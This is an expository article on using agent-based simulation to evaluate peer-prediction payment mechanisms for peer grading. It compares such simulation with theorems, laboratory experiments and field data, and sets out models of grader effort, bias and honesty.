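# Agent-based simulation as a way to evaluate mechanisms

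## Mechanisms, effort and simulated agents

In economics and computer science, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into payments, grades or allocations. Auctions are mechanisms, and so are the procedures school districts use to match children to schools. Agent-based simulation is one way to test how well a mechanism works. A researcher programs many artificial participants, or agents, with rules of behaviour, applies the mechanism to their reports, and examines what each agent receives. The method is most useful when important facts about the participants, such as how hard they tried, leave no record that an outsider could check.

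Peer grading is a case of this kind. In a large online course the staff cannot read every submission, so the students grade each other's work. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, put the usual load at three to six submissions per assignment, over roughly ten assignments. Grading takes time, and many students will do it badly unless it counts toward their own mark, so the course gives credit for it. But it is hard to tell who has earned the credit, because a student who reads an essay twice and a student who skims the first paragraph may both give it a 7. To check every grade against the score the essay deserved, the staff would have to grade all the essays themselves. The course therefore has to reward careful grading without knowing the true scores, a task that Burrell and Schoenebeck call meta-grading, or grading the graders.

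A grader's *signal* is their private impression of what a submission is worth. The *report* is the number the grader hands in, which may differ from the signal. The *reward*, or payment, is what the mechanism gives the grader in return, here course credit. A *strategy* is a rule that maps signals to reports, such as "report what I saw" or "always write 10".

A grader's signal can differ from the true score because of bias or random error. *Bias* is a grader's steady tendency to score too high or too low. *Effort* is the time and attention a grader puts into grading, and it reduces random error. A simulation represents effort as a number, with higher values making the signal more accurate. Effort, bias and the true score are all latent variables, meaning they affect the outcome but nobody can observe them directly.

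### Paying graders without the answers

Peer prediction mechanisms reward people according to how their reports compare with other people's when the true answer is unavailable. The simplest scoring rule for graders is mean squared error (MSE). The course averages all the reports on a submission to get a consensus grade, and each grader's score is minus the squared difference between their report and the consensus, so the highest possible score is zero. Under output agreement, a grader gets 1 for matching a randomly chosen fellow grader and 0 otherwise.

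The Peer Truth Serum (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) also rewards matching reports, but divides the reward by the report's frequency, so agreeing on a rare score earns more than agreeing on a common one. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) introduces Φ-divergence pairing, which rewards two graders when their reports on a shared submission are correlated and penalises them when their reports on two different submissions are correlated.

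Suppose four students grade the same essay and report 6, 7, 8 and 7. The consensus is 28/4 = 7, so their MSE rewards are −1, 0, −1 and 0. For output agreement, Burrell and Schoenebeck average over all possible partners instead of drawing one, which makes the rewards less random. The students who reported 6 and 8 match none of their three possible partners and get 0. Each student who reported 7 matches one of the three and gets 1/3.

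Their version of the Peer Truth Serum treats the eleven scores from 0 to 10 as equally common at the start of term, so a match earns 11 and each 7 earns 11/3.

| Report | MSE | Output agreement | Peer Truth Serum, first assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 11/3 |

Later the frequencies come from the class's own past reports. If a quarter of those reports are 7s, a match on 7 earns 4, while a match on a score that appears in one report in fifty earns 50.

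Φ-divergence pairing cannot score this essay by itself, because the penalty needs reports on other submissions. Its main ingredient is the ratio

$$JP(x,y) = \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

which measures how much more often the reports x and y occur together on the same submission than they would by chance. Φ is a convex function that the designer picks, and it fixes how the ratio turns into a payment. With one common choice, the total variation distance, the formula shrinks to a comparison. The pair gets 1 if their reports on the shared essay are a likelier-than-chance combination and their reports on the two different essays are not. They get −1 in the reverse case, and 0 when both combinations fall on the same side of chance.

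The penalty in Φ-divergence pairing removes the reward for agreeing without reading. If all four students write 10 without opening the essay, MSE does not penalize them, and output agreement gives each of them the full reward of 1. The Peer Truth Serum also rewards them, though less as 10s accumulate in the record. Under Φ-divergence pairing, they agree on different essays just as often as on the same one, so the penalty cancels the reward.

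### Equilibrium and honesty

Under output agreement, if every other student writes 10, a student who writes something else gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. Everyone writing 10 is therefore an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is in each participant's interest. In the strong version, honesty is best whatever the others do. Peer prediction usually offers a weaker version in which, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), each participant does best by making an effort and telling the truth so long as all the others do the same.

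MSE does not guarantee even that. In the example, the student who reported 8 could have moved the consensus to 6.75 and cut the charge from 1 to about 0.06 by writing 7 instead. Any student who sees an 8 but expects classmates to see 7s has a reason to write 7.

Output agreement does have a truthful equilibrium, on one condition: whatever score a grader sees, that same score must be the grader's best guess at what a peer saw. The condition can fail for unusual work. Say a grader sees a 3 in a class where most essays deserve about a 7, and reckons that a peer saw a 3 with probability 0.25 and a 4 with probability 0.30. Output agreement then pays more, on average, for writing 4. Under the Peer Truth Serum the expected payment for reporting x after seeing s is

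$$\frac{\Pr(x \mid s)}{R(x)}$$

where R(x) is the frequency of x in the record. If 3s make up 1% of reports and 4s make up 4%, writing 3 is worth 25 on average and writing 4 is worth 7.5, so the honest report wins. This rule needs a different condition, namely that seeing a score raises the probability of a peer having seen it by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other score. It also needs the record to be close to what the grader believed beforehand. Where it is not, the guarantee loosens, and a grader may do better with a report other than the signal.

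*Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018) briefly states the standing objection to peer prediction, which is that it rewards coordination rather than accuracy and has uninformative equilibria as well as the honest one. Φ-divergence pairing handles the crudest case, in which the whole class always writes 10, but not a subtler one that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raise. Students could settle on grading something quick to check, such as typing errors, which may have little to do with the quality of the argument. Because typing errors vary from essay to essay, two graders who count them will agree more on a shared essay than across different ones, and will earn the reward with much less work.

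Most of these guarantees concern expected payments. A judgement based on expected results is *ex ante*, and one based on the results that occurred is *ex post*. Burrell and Schoenebeck give the example of a student who has an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F. The expected grade is 3.2 on the usual four-point scale, slightly better than a B, but a student who did B-grade work and received the F would not call the grading fair.

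The same problem could affect the essay with reports of 6, 7, 8 and 7. If it deserved an 8, the most accurate of the four graders got the joint-lowest payment from MSE and nothing from output agreement. How often this happens over a term affects measurement integrity, Burrell and Schoenebeck's term for how strongly rewards track the quality of reports. The staff of a real course can hardly find out how often it happens, because they don't have the true scores.

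### Agent-based models

An agent-based model (ABM) is a program in which individually represented agents act and interact by stated rules, so that a researcher can observe the collective result. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe agents that typically differ, each with its own data and rules of behaviour. A rule may be as broad as seeking more utility or as narrow as cutting prices by 5% when inventory is high. The collective result comes from the agents' interactions, because the modeller does not write it into the program.

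For peer grading, the program works through a course one assignment at a time. It draws a true score for each submission and assigns the submission to four graders. It generates each grader's signal from the true score and the grader's bias and effort, then turns the signal into a report using the grader's strategy. The mechanism receives only the reports, but the researcher also has the true scores and effort levels and can compare the payments with them. The model's *data-generating process* is the full set of rules and probabilities that produce the true scores, signals and reports. These agents are simple by the standards of the field. They do not learn from one assignment to the next, and they affect each other only through the mechanism, when one student's report changes another's payment.

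The approach has roots in Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation from the 1960s and in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, which pitted computer programs against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The economist Leigh Tesfatsion coined the name "agent-based computational economics" in August 1996. Tesfatsion's *Agent-Based Computational Economics* (2022) recounts this history and compares testing a design to filling a bucket with water to see whether it leaks. Mechanism design was an early concern. Tesfatsion's 2002 survey, also titled *Agent-Based Computational Economics*, lists it as one of two basic aims, along with explaining how large-scale regularities arise.

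A single run of an ABM covers one case, whereas a theorem about equilibrium covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of. Axtell and Farmer call a run a "sufficiency theorem" because it shows that particular starting conditions and rules are enough to produce a particular result. More runs with other random numbers and settings widen the claim but don't make it general. Tesfatsion, following the economist Kenneth Judd, replies that a theorem is itself a collection of examples, and that the relevance of the examples matters more than their number. This reply is fair when the theorem's assumptions exclude the case at hand, as the condition for output agreement excludes the grader who saw a 3. It is less reassuring to a designer worried about cheating, because the harmful trick may be one that nobody programmed.

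An ABM starts with assumed grader biases and true grades and generates reports from them. Fitting a statistical model to data does the reverse. In 2013, Chris Piech and colleagues used peer-grading records from the online platform Coursera to estimate each grader's bias and the true grades. The two approaches can use very similar equations. Burrell and Schoenebeck gave their simulated class a structure similar to one of Piech's models, but they assumed the graders' biases instead of estimating them from data.

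In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the rules and payments, and real people supply the behaviour. In an agent-based model (ABM), the researcher also specifies the behaviour. This gives the researcher more control than is possible in a laboratory, but simulated students cannot turn out lazier or more cunning than the program allows.

Gode and Sunder used that control in an influential study of the continuous double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers post offers at any time and trade when the offers meet. Their simulated traders had "zero intelligence" and made random offers, subject only to a budget constraint, whereas human subjects cannot stop using their judgement on request. Tesfatsion reports that the market still came close to 100% efficiency, which means that most of the efficiency came from the auction's structure and not from anything the traders had learned.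 Tesfatsion places human-subject experiments and agent-based models at the two ends of a range, with experiments that mix people and programs in between, and noted in 2022 that researchers had yet to explore these mixed experiments systematically.

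## Properties that laboratories, field data and theorems leave untested

A property of a mechanism can be hard to test for several reasons, and a method that addresses one may not help with another.

The most basic obstacle to testing is that the quantity of interest may be hidden, as effort is in peer grading. In auctions, the hidden quantity is a trader's private value, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Economists measure an auction's efficiency by dividing the profit that traders made by the profit available at the equilibrium price, where supply meets demand. Both figures depend on private values, which are not public in most practical settings (Niu and Parsons, 2018, *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*). An exchange's records contain only the offers, and a trader who wants a profit will not offer their true limit.

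Researchers who can measure how accurate reports are may still not know what made them accurate or inaccurate. A new payment rule can make students read more carefully, and it can also change the scores they report after reading. A grader who reads an essay twice and then writes 7 because classmates will probably write 7 can end up as far from the true score as an honest grader who skimmed.

Some important behaviour never appears in field data. If a course gives full credit to everyone who takes part, students have no reason to learn how to exploit the Peer Truth Serum, and years of data from the course will contain no attempts. Researchers can replay a mechanism on old reports, as Shnayder and Parkes did in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* with three million assessments from the online platform edX, but a replay cannot show how students would respond to the new rule.

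Subjects may also fail to understand the rules. Few students would follow an explanation of Φ-divergence pairing, which uses a convex function and estimated ratios. Burrell (2023), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*, observes that it is difficult to explain a mechanism's mathematics in a way that makes its incentives apparent. If subjects then misreport, either the mechanism or the instructions could be at fault. Subjects might discover the incentives by playing repeatedly, but an experiment with enough rounds for that can be costly.

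Finally, some events happen only once. The same students cannot retake a course under a different rule without remembering the first attempt. Measurement integrity is an average over all the outcomes that a data-generating process could produce, and one term supplies only one of them. The records cannot distinguish a student who had an 80% chance of an A but received an F from one who was always going to fail.

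### Separating effort from strategy

Researchers can study strategy by itself by designing a task that takes no effort. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) used such a task for the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house, which is equally likely to be of type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at type A and 70% at type B, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays them according to their claims.

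One version of the game had three players, and the clown compared each player's claim with that of one other player. A player earned $1.50 if both claims were M&M's and $1.20 if both were gummy bears. If the claims differed, a player earned $0.10 for claiming M&M's and $0.30 for claiming gummy bears.

When a player receives an M&M, the chance that any other player holds one rises from 45% to 59%. If the others are honest, this player can expect about $0.92 for telling the truth and $0.67 for lying, while a player with a gummy bear can expect about $0.90 and $0.57. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming M&M's regardless of what they hold, which pays each player $1.50.

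Gao and colleagues compared four payment rules of this kind with a flat fee. The main experiment had 1,988 players in 861 games, each lasting 20 or 30 rounds.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with all claiming M&M's, and at most 5% in honesty |
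| Three players, both claims pay alike | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with all claiming gummy bears, and under 4% in honesty |
| Four players, identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game reached the honest equilibrium |
| Four players, identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game reached the honest equilibrium |
| Flat fee, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

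The two four-player rules discouraged players from all making the same claim but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, possibly because the payment table was too complicated for them to work out what to do.

Even in this simple game, the researchers could not observe strategies directly. They knew which sweet each player held because they had dealt it, but a player who holds an M&M and claims an M&M may be honest or may be claiming M&M's every time. Gao and colleagues inferred the strategies with a hidden Markov model, which estimates unobserved states from a sequence of observed actions. Each state was a strategy, and players could switch strategies between rounds. A simpler method, which identified the point after which everyone's claims fitted one equilibrium, gave almost the same results.

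The experiment is good evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other. It is weaker evidence about peer grading, because judging an essay takes work and looking at a sweet does not. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. The players also stayed in the same small groups and saw a summary of each other's past claims, which made coordination easier than it would be for graders whose partners keep changing.

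The project took 65 days and 3,533 recruits, including a pilot. Getting several strangers online at the same moment, when each could take part only once, was probably a bigger constraint than money. The published averages imply that players in the main experiment earned less than $4,000 in total. In the pilot, people waited so long for a game to start that some had stopped paying attention before it began.

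In a real course, effort matters again, and its effects are hard to separate from those of strategy. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) ran a trial in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They used the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing, which Burrell and Schoenebeck describe as essentially a prototype of the Peer Truth Serum. Students graded parts of each other's quizzes for bonus points. One group earned points under this mechanism, one under output agreement and one at a flat rate, and the groups swapped rules between quizzes until each had used all three. The teaching assistants' marks for the same work served as the true answers.

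On the first two quizzes, where each student graded four part-solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the rules. On the third quiz, each student graded ten. The share of grades with errors was 6.88% for the 16 students under the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing, 10.48% for the 16 under output agreement and 11.98% for the 14 at the flat rate. The new mechanism's advantage had a p-value of 0.0255 against output agreement and 0.0497 against the flat rate. These results are fragile because a Bonferroni correction for testing three quizzes would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and neither comparison would pass.

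Taken at face value, the result is the opposite of the Halloween game's, where the flat fee produced the most honesty, possibly because checking code takes work and a flat rate gave students little reason to do it properly. But Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that the trial did not establish whether accuracy improved because students tried harder or because they behaved less strategically. Under output agreement, a student could profit by writing the most common answer, and the new rule reduces that temptation even for a student who reads no more carefully.

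Students in the flat-rate group could not earn more by distorting the grades they gave, so their errors more likely came from carelessness. This would suggest that the new rule did better than the flat rate because it increased effort. But the p-value for that comparison is 0.0497, and students may grade classmates leniently even when they aren't paid to.

### Whether users understand the rules

In a simulation, the researcher can set effort and strategy separately and doesn't have to explain the payment rule to anyone. Burrell makes this second point a central argument for the method. The researcher can program agents to follow a given strategy exactly, or let them learn over many rounds which reports pay best. Researchers can then study a mechanism's properties before working out how to explain it to users.

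One objection is that comprehension is part of how a mechanism performs. A rule that rewards honesty on paper has failed if people misreport when they see it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found this with the binarized scoring rule, a popular way of asking experimental subjects what they believe. In their version, a participant states the probability q that a selected urn is red. If it is red, the participant wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If it is blue, the probability is 1 − q². For someone who believes that the chance of red is p, the overall probability of winning is

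$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)(1-q^2) = 1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p, so an honest answer gives the best chance of winning, whatever the participant's attitude to risk. A modest lie reduces that chance very little. A participant who believes the probability is 0.8 wins 84% of the time by answering 0.8 and 83% by answering 0.7.

Beliefs can't be observed directly either, so Danz and colleagues told participants the true probability before asking for it and counted any other answer as false. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. When the screen displayed the chances of winning attached to each answer, 41.5% of answers were false, compared with 21.7% when participants were told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning. The gap was wider for probabilities other than 0.5, at 52.8% against 20.3%.

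When participants were shown the numbers, their false answers leaned towards 0.5. Changing an answer from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue, which may appeal to someone who wants to hedge. Poor arithmetic seems to explain only some of the false answers. When Danz and colleagues supplied a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, 39.8% of answers for the uneven probabilities were still false.

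Danz and colleagues propose that a mechanism should be incentive compatible in behaviour as well as in theory. They suggest two minimum tests. Telling people about the incentives should make them more honest, and most people should pick the theoretically best option when they choose among the payoffs directly. The binarized scoring rule failed both tests. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers.

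*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Because it used the same participants' answers, it cannot rule out that the size of the effect depends on the original screens and wording. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, which summarises a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports a milder result from another setting, where incentive-compatible methods did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions.

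A course could try to avoid the problem by keeping the formula from its students and telling them only that honesty is in their interest, but this might not work for long. In another version of the urn experiment, participants began without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. False answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Students who see their grading credit every week would have a similar opportunity to learn.

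Simulating agents that follow instructions perfectly would never have revealed any of this. Burrell replies that researchers can base the agents' behaviour on findings from human subjects, for instance by programming some graders to pull their reports towards the middle of the scale. But someone has to run the human experiment first, and a rate measured with coloured urns may not hold for essay grading.

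The objection therefore weakens good simulated results more than bad ones. If a mechanism rewards careless agents as much as careful ones even when they all report honestly, explaining it more clearly to students is unlikely to fix the problem. A mechanism that does well in simulation still needs a trial with people who have read the instructions.

### What theorems leave open

Proving a theorem doesn't require recruiting or instructing participants, but it does require assumptions, and these differ between mechanisms. Burrell explains that this can make the mechanisms' guarantees impossible to rank. One mechanism may offer a stronger kind of equilibrium than another but require a stronger assumption, or achieve the stronger equilibrium only approximately.

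The theorems do not establish whether output agreement or the Peer Truth Serum is more robust in a particular class. The grader who saw a 3 did better by lying under output agreement and by telling the truth under the Peer Truth Serum. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a grader sees a 7 and believes a peer saw a 7 with probability 0.32 and an 8 with probability 0.24. Under output agreement, the grader does better by honestly reporting 7. But if 7s make up 30% of past reports and 8s make up 20%, the expected reward under the Peer Truth Serum is 0.32/0.30, or about 1.07, for reporting 7 and 0.24/0.20 = 1.2 for reporting 8. Which mechanism is more robust depends on how many graders are in each position and how much they stand to gain.

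The assumptions may not hold in practice. Burrell and Schoenebeck credit Shnayder and Parkes with showing that peer assessment probably violates the conditions that both mechanisms rely on, especially when graders can choose from many scores. Similarly, Niu and Parsons write that auction theorists typically simplify their models to get results, which makes those results hard to apply to real markets.

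A proof that honesty is an equilibrium does not show that people will settle on it, and hardly any group in the Halloween game did.

Burrell also doubts that theorems about ex post payments would give tight bounds, and a rough calculation suggests why. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If a student grades four submissions on each of ten assignments under output agreement, and we treat the 40 rewards as independent numbers between 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees at least a 95% chance that the student's average reward will fall within about 0.21 of its expected value.

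If a careful grader expects an average of 0.35 and a careless one expects 0.25, the guaranteed ranges run from 0.14 to 0.56 and from 0.04 to 0.46. These ranges mostly overlap, so the bound does little to show how often the careless grader will finish ahead. Under the Peer Truth Serum, where a match on a rare score can earn 50, the same formula gives a margin of nearly 11, far too wide to separate two graders whose average payments are in single figures. The real spread would be smaller in both cases. A simulation can measure it by running the term many times, but the researcher must first specify every detail of the class.

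The four sources of evidence compare as follows.

| Source | What the researcher controls | What the researcher can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Assumptions about signals, beliefs and rationality | Whether honesty is an equilibrium in every case that meets the assumptions | Cases outside the assumptions, which equilibrium people reach, and how payments turn out in a single term |
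| Laboratory experiment | Rules, payments and often the signals | Reports and, where the researcher assigns the signals, whether each report matches its signal | Strategies, except by inference; effort, if the task requires none; behaviour over long periods |
| Field data | Usually little, though a trial can assign different rules to different groups | Reports, payments and sometimes an expert's answer | Effort, private signals, and responses to rules that nobody has yet used |
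| Simulation | The whole model, including effort, bias and strategy | True scores, signals, reports and payments over as many runs as needed | Behaviour that nobody programmed, and whether real users would understand the rules |

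## Effort as a number the experimenter sets

In a simulation, the researcher can set each agent's effort to any level, leave everything else unchanged and run the term again. A teacher can encourage students to grade more carefully but cannot raise their care by a fixed amount. Comparing simulated runs isolates the effect of effort only if the effort parameter changes only the accuracy of an agent's signal, so the model has to treat ability, bias and honesty separately.

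Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, drew most of these distinctions for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an image contains adult content. A worker's ability is the probability of judging correctly when trying as hard as possible, and it can differ from worker to worker. A worker who makes no effort does no better than a coin flip. Having formed a judgement, the worker can report it or report something else. In the version where effort e can take any value from 0 to 1, the probability of a correct judgement rises in a straight line from one half to the worker's maximum:

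$$p(e) = \tfrac{1}{2} + e\left(p_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A worker with a maximum accuracy of 0.9 who works at half effort is right 70% of the time, and so is a worker with a maximum of 0.7 who works at full effort. An observer with a complete record of their right and wrong answers could not tell them apart, although better pay might improve the first worker's answers and could not improve the second's.

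Some models have no separate parameter for ability. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026), which studies how to pay representatives who vote on a blockchain's affairs, gives a voter with effort x a correct signal with probability 1/2 + x, so effort is accuracy above chance. Burrell and Schoenebeck also leave ability out. Their simulated graders differ in effort and bias, and one could relabel the effort parameter "skill" without changing the program. The label matters once agents choose their effort, because people cannot choose their skill.

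| Attribute | What it changes in a simulated grader |
|---|---|
| Effort | How widely the signals scatter |
| Ability | How narrow the scatter can get when the grader tries hardest |
| Bias | The value around which the signals scatter |
| Honesty | Whether the report equals the signal |

Real grading records mix these attributes. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) estimated each grader's bias and "reliability" from 63,199 grades in two online courses. Reliability is how close a grader's scores come to the true score after correcting for bias, so it combines effort with ability and anything else that scatters grades. Bias had a correlation of 0.33 between consecutive assignments, while reliability had little. That could mean effort varies from week to week, but the estimates may be too noisy to reveal a stable trait, since each grader gave only four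 or five grades per assignment. Students who scored well on their own work were somewhat more reliable graders, perhaps because they knew the material or were conscientious.

Graders in these courses also tended to score towards the mean, marking weak work up and strong work down. The records cannot show whether they believed these scores were right or chose them out of caution.

The importance of reliability seems to differ between courses. In the first of the two courses, correcting for bias cut the typical error in a grade from 7.95 to 5.42 percentage points, and also letting reliability vary reduced it only to 5.40. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) instead reports that low reliability caused more error than bias did. Neither set of records gives modellers a realistic value for effort.

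### Careful and careless graders

The simplest of Burrell and Schoenebeck's models has two kinds of grader, active and passive. Each impression of an essay is a random draw from a binomial distribution, which counts the successes in a fixed number of trials. An essay that deserves a 7 gets ten trials, each with a 70% chance of success, so the draws average 7 with a variance of 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1.

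A passive grader takes one draw and uses it as the signal. An active grader takes three, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. Averaging three independent draws divides the variance by three, to 0.7, and rounding adds back roughly 0.07. The passive grader's signal is exactly 7 about 27% of the time and within one point of 7 about 70% of the time, compared with 45% and 93% for the active grader.

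Averaging more draws does not reduce a grader's bias. Suppose an active grader tends to score two points too high, so that their draws for the same essay centre on 9, with a variance of 0.9. Averaging three draws reduces the variance to 0.3, but the expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, or 4.3. An unbiased passive grader has an expected squared error of only 2.1, so a mechanism that rewarded accuracy perfectly would reward the passive grader more. Only about one grader in twenty in the simulated class has a bias of two points or more, but smaller biases still weaken the link between effort and accuracy. Burrell and Schoenebeck therefore ran this model both with and without bias.

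The binomial distribution also makes effort matter more for some essays than for others. The variance of a single draw is 2.5 for an essay that deserves a 5, 0.9 for one that deserves a 9, and zero for one that deserves a 10, so every unbiased grader, however careless, gives a perfect essay a 10. This is a side effect of the distribution, and real graders do miss excellent work.

Treating the draws as independent is a more serious simplification, because a student who misunderstands an argument on the first reading may well misunderstand it on the second. If the three draws had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging them would reduce the variance from 2.1 to 1.4 instead of to 0.7, so the extra effort would have half the benefit.

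### A sliding scale of effort

For their main experiments, Burrell and Schoenebeck replaced the two types with a continuous parameter, λ, which the program picks at random between 0 and 2 for each grader. Each signal is based on 1 + X draws, where X is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. A higher λ makes extra draws more likely but doesn't guarantee any.

With n draws, the noise variance for an essay that deserves a 7 is 2.1/n before rounding. To find the expected variance for a given λ, we average 1/n over the possible numbers of draws:

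$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+X}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k+1}\cdot\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} = \frac{e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\lambda^{k+1}}{(k+1)!} = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

The final sum is the series for e^λ without its first term, which is 1, so the expected noise variance is 2.1(1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

| λ | Average number of draws | Chance of only one draw | Expected noise variance |
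|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 100% | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 61% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 37% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 0.91 |

A grader with λ = 2 takes three draws on average, like the active grader, but has a noise variance of 0.91 instead of 0.7, because an occasional single draw raises the variance more than an occasional fourth or fifth draw lowers it. The model also allows for off days, with about an 8% chance that a grader with λ = 0.5 will take more draws on any one essay than a grader with λ = 2.

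### Mixing work and guesswork

Averaging draws suits numerical scores but makes little sense for categories, since nobody can average "positive" and "can't tell". Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, used a different model for such tasks, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, adopted it in a paper that rates mechanisms by comparing them with expert checks on a share of the tasks. The model starts from an error table, or confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each signal for each true answer. One table, "work", describes an agent at full effort, and another, "shirk", describes an agent who guesses. An agent with effort e has the mixture

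$$\Gamma(e) = e\,\Gamma_{\text{work}} + (1-e)\,\Gamma_{\text{shirk}}$$

Xu and colleagues used four categories and made every guess equally likely. When a task's true answer is the third category, the probabilities are as follows.

| Effort | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 (correct) | Signal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.033 | 0.062 | 0.866 | 0.039 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.558 | 0.145 |
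| e = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correct entry in the middle row is 0.5 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.558. Accuracy across all four categories, weighted by frequency, is about 75% at full effort and 50% at half effort.

Xu and colleagues estimated the "work" table from real labels. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) uses almost identical figures and traces them to 110 people who labelled the sentiment of 300 tweets. Nobody observed how hard those people worked, so setting e = 1 reproduces the accuracy of an ordinary paid crowd, which may be well short of what people can do. Zhang and Schoenebeck cite a study in which 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk failed at least one validity check.

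They also describe two ways to label tweets with moderate effort. A worker can label some tweets properly and skip the rest, or read only the first sentence of each. The mixture fits the worker who skips tweets, since e is then the share of tweets the worker reads. It fits the other worker poorly, because first sentences mislead different workers in the same direction, and workers can coordinate on cues that take so little effort to read.

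### Effort that agents choose

So far the researcher has set the agents' effort. This is enough to test whether a mechanism pays careful graders more than careless ones, but not whether the difference in pay would persuade anyone to be careful. Testing that requires giving effort a cost and having the agents weigh it against the payment.

Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both set the cost of effort e at e², so each additional unit of effort adds more to the cost than the last. Raising effort from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. An agent's utility is its expected payment minus this cost.

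Suppose the designer wants everyone to work at effort ξ. If a little more effort would raise an agent's expected payment by more than it costs, the agent will work harder than ξ, and if it would raise the payment by less, the agent will ease off. Effort can stay at ξ only if the two balance:

$$\left.\frac{\partial\,E[\text{payment}_i]}{\partial e_i}\right|_{e_i=\xi} = 2\xi$$

The right-hand side is the slope of e² at ξ. Economists call this a first-order condition, and it fixes the size of the payment.

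Xu and colleagues work through a contest between two agents in which the higher score wins the whole prize, W. The quality of an agent's work varies around the agent's effort with variance 1, and the scoring adds an error with variance σ². When both agents are at ξ, a small increase in one agent's effort raises that agent's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(2√(π(σ² + 1))). Multiplying this by W and setting the result equal to 2ξ gives

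$$W = 4\xi\sqrt{\pi(\sigma^2+1)}$$

Sustaining an effort of 0.5 requires a prize of about 3.54 if the scoring is free of error and about 5.01 if σ² = 1. Noisier scoring requires a larger prize because extra effort has less effect on who wins.

The same reasoning covers larger groups. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues pay each agent an amount C for every other agent beaten. To produce the target effort, C must equal the marginal cost at that effort divided by the number of extra agents beaten per unit of effort. The formula in their paper has this fraction upside down. If the target effort is 0.6, the marginal cost there is 1.2, and a unit of effort would beat 20 more agents, then C is 1.2/20 = 0.06.

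Meeting the condition does not guarantee an equilibrium, because it rules out only small changes in effort. In the two-agent contest with error-free scoring, a target effort of 3.5 requires a prize of about 24.8. If both agents work at 3.5, each expects a utility of 0.157, but an agent who does nothing while the other works at 3.5 expects 0.165, because it has a slim chance of winning by luck. Zhang and Schoenebeck assume in their theory that the condition is sufficient, and they report that it was sufficient for the mechanisms and costs they simulated. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* checks every change that a single voter could make, large or small, which is safer.

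Agents must also be willing to take part. Zhang and Schoenebeck describe a contest in which ten agents each put in $10 worth of effort for a single prize of $80. The incentive to work may be exactly right, but each agent loses $2 on average and would do better not to enter.

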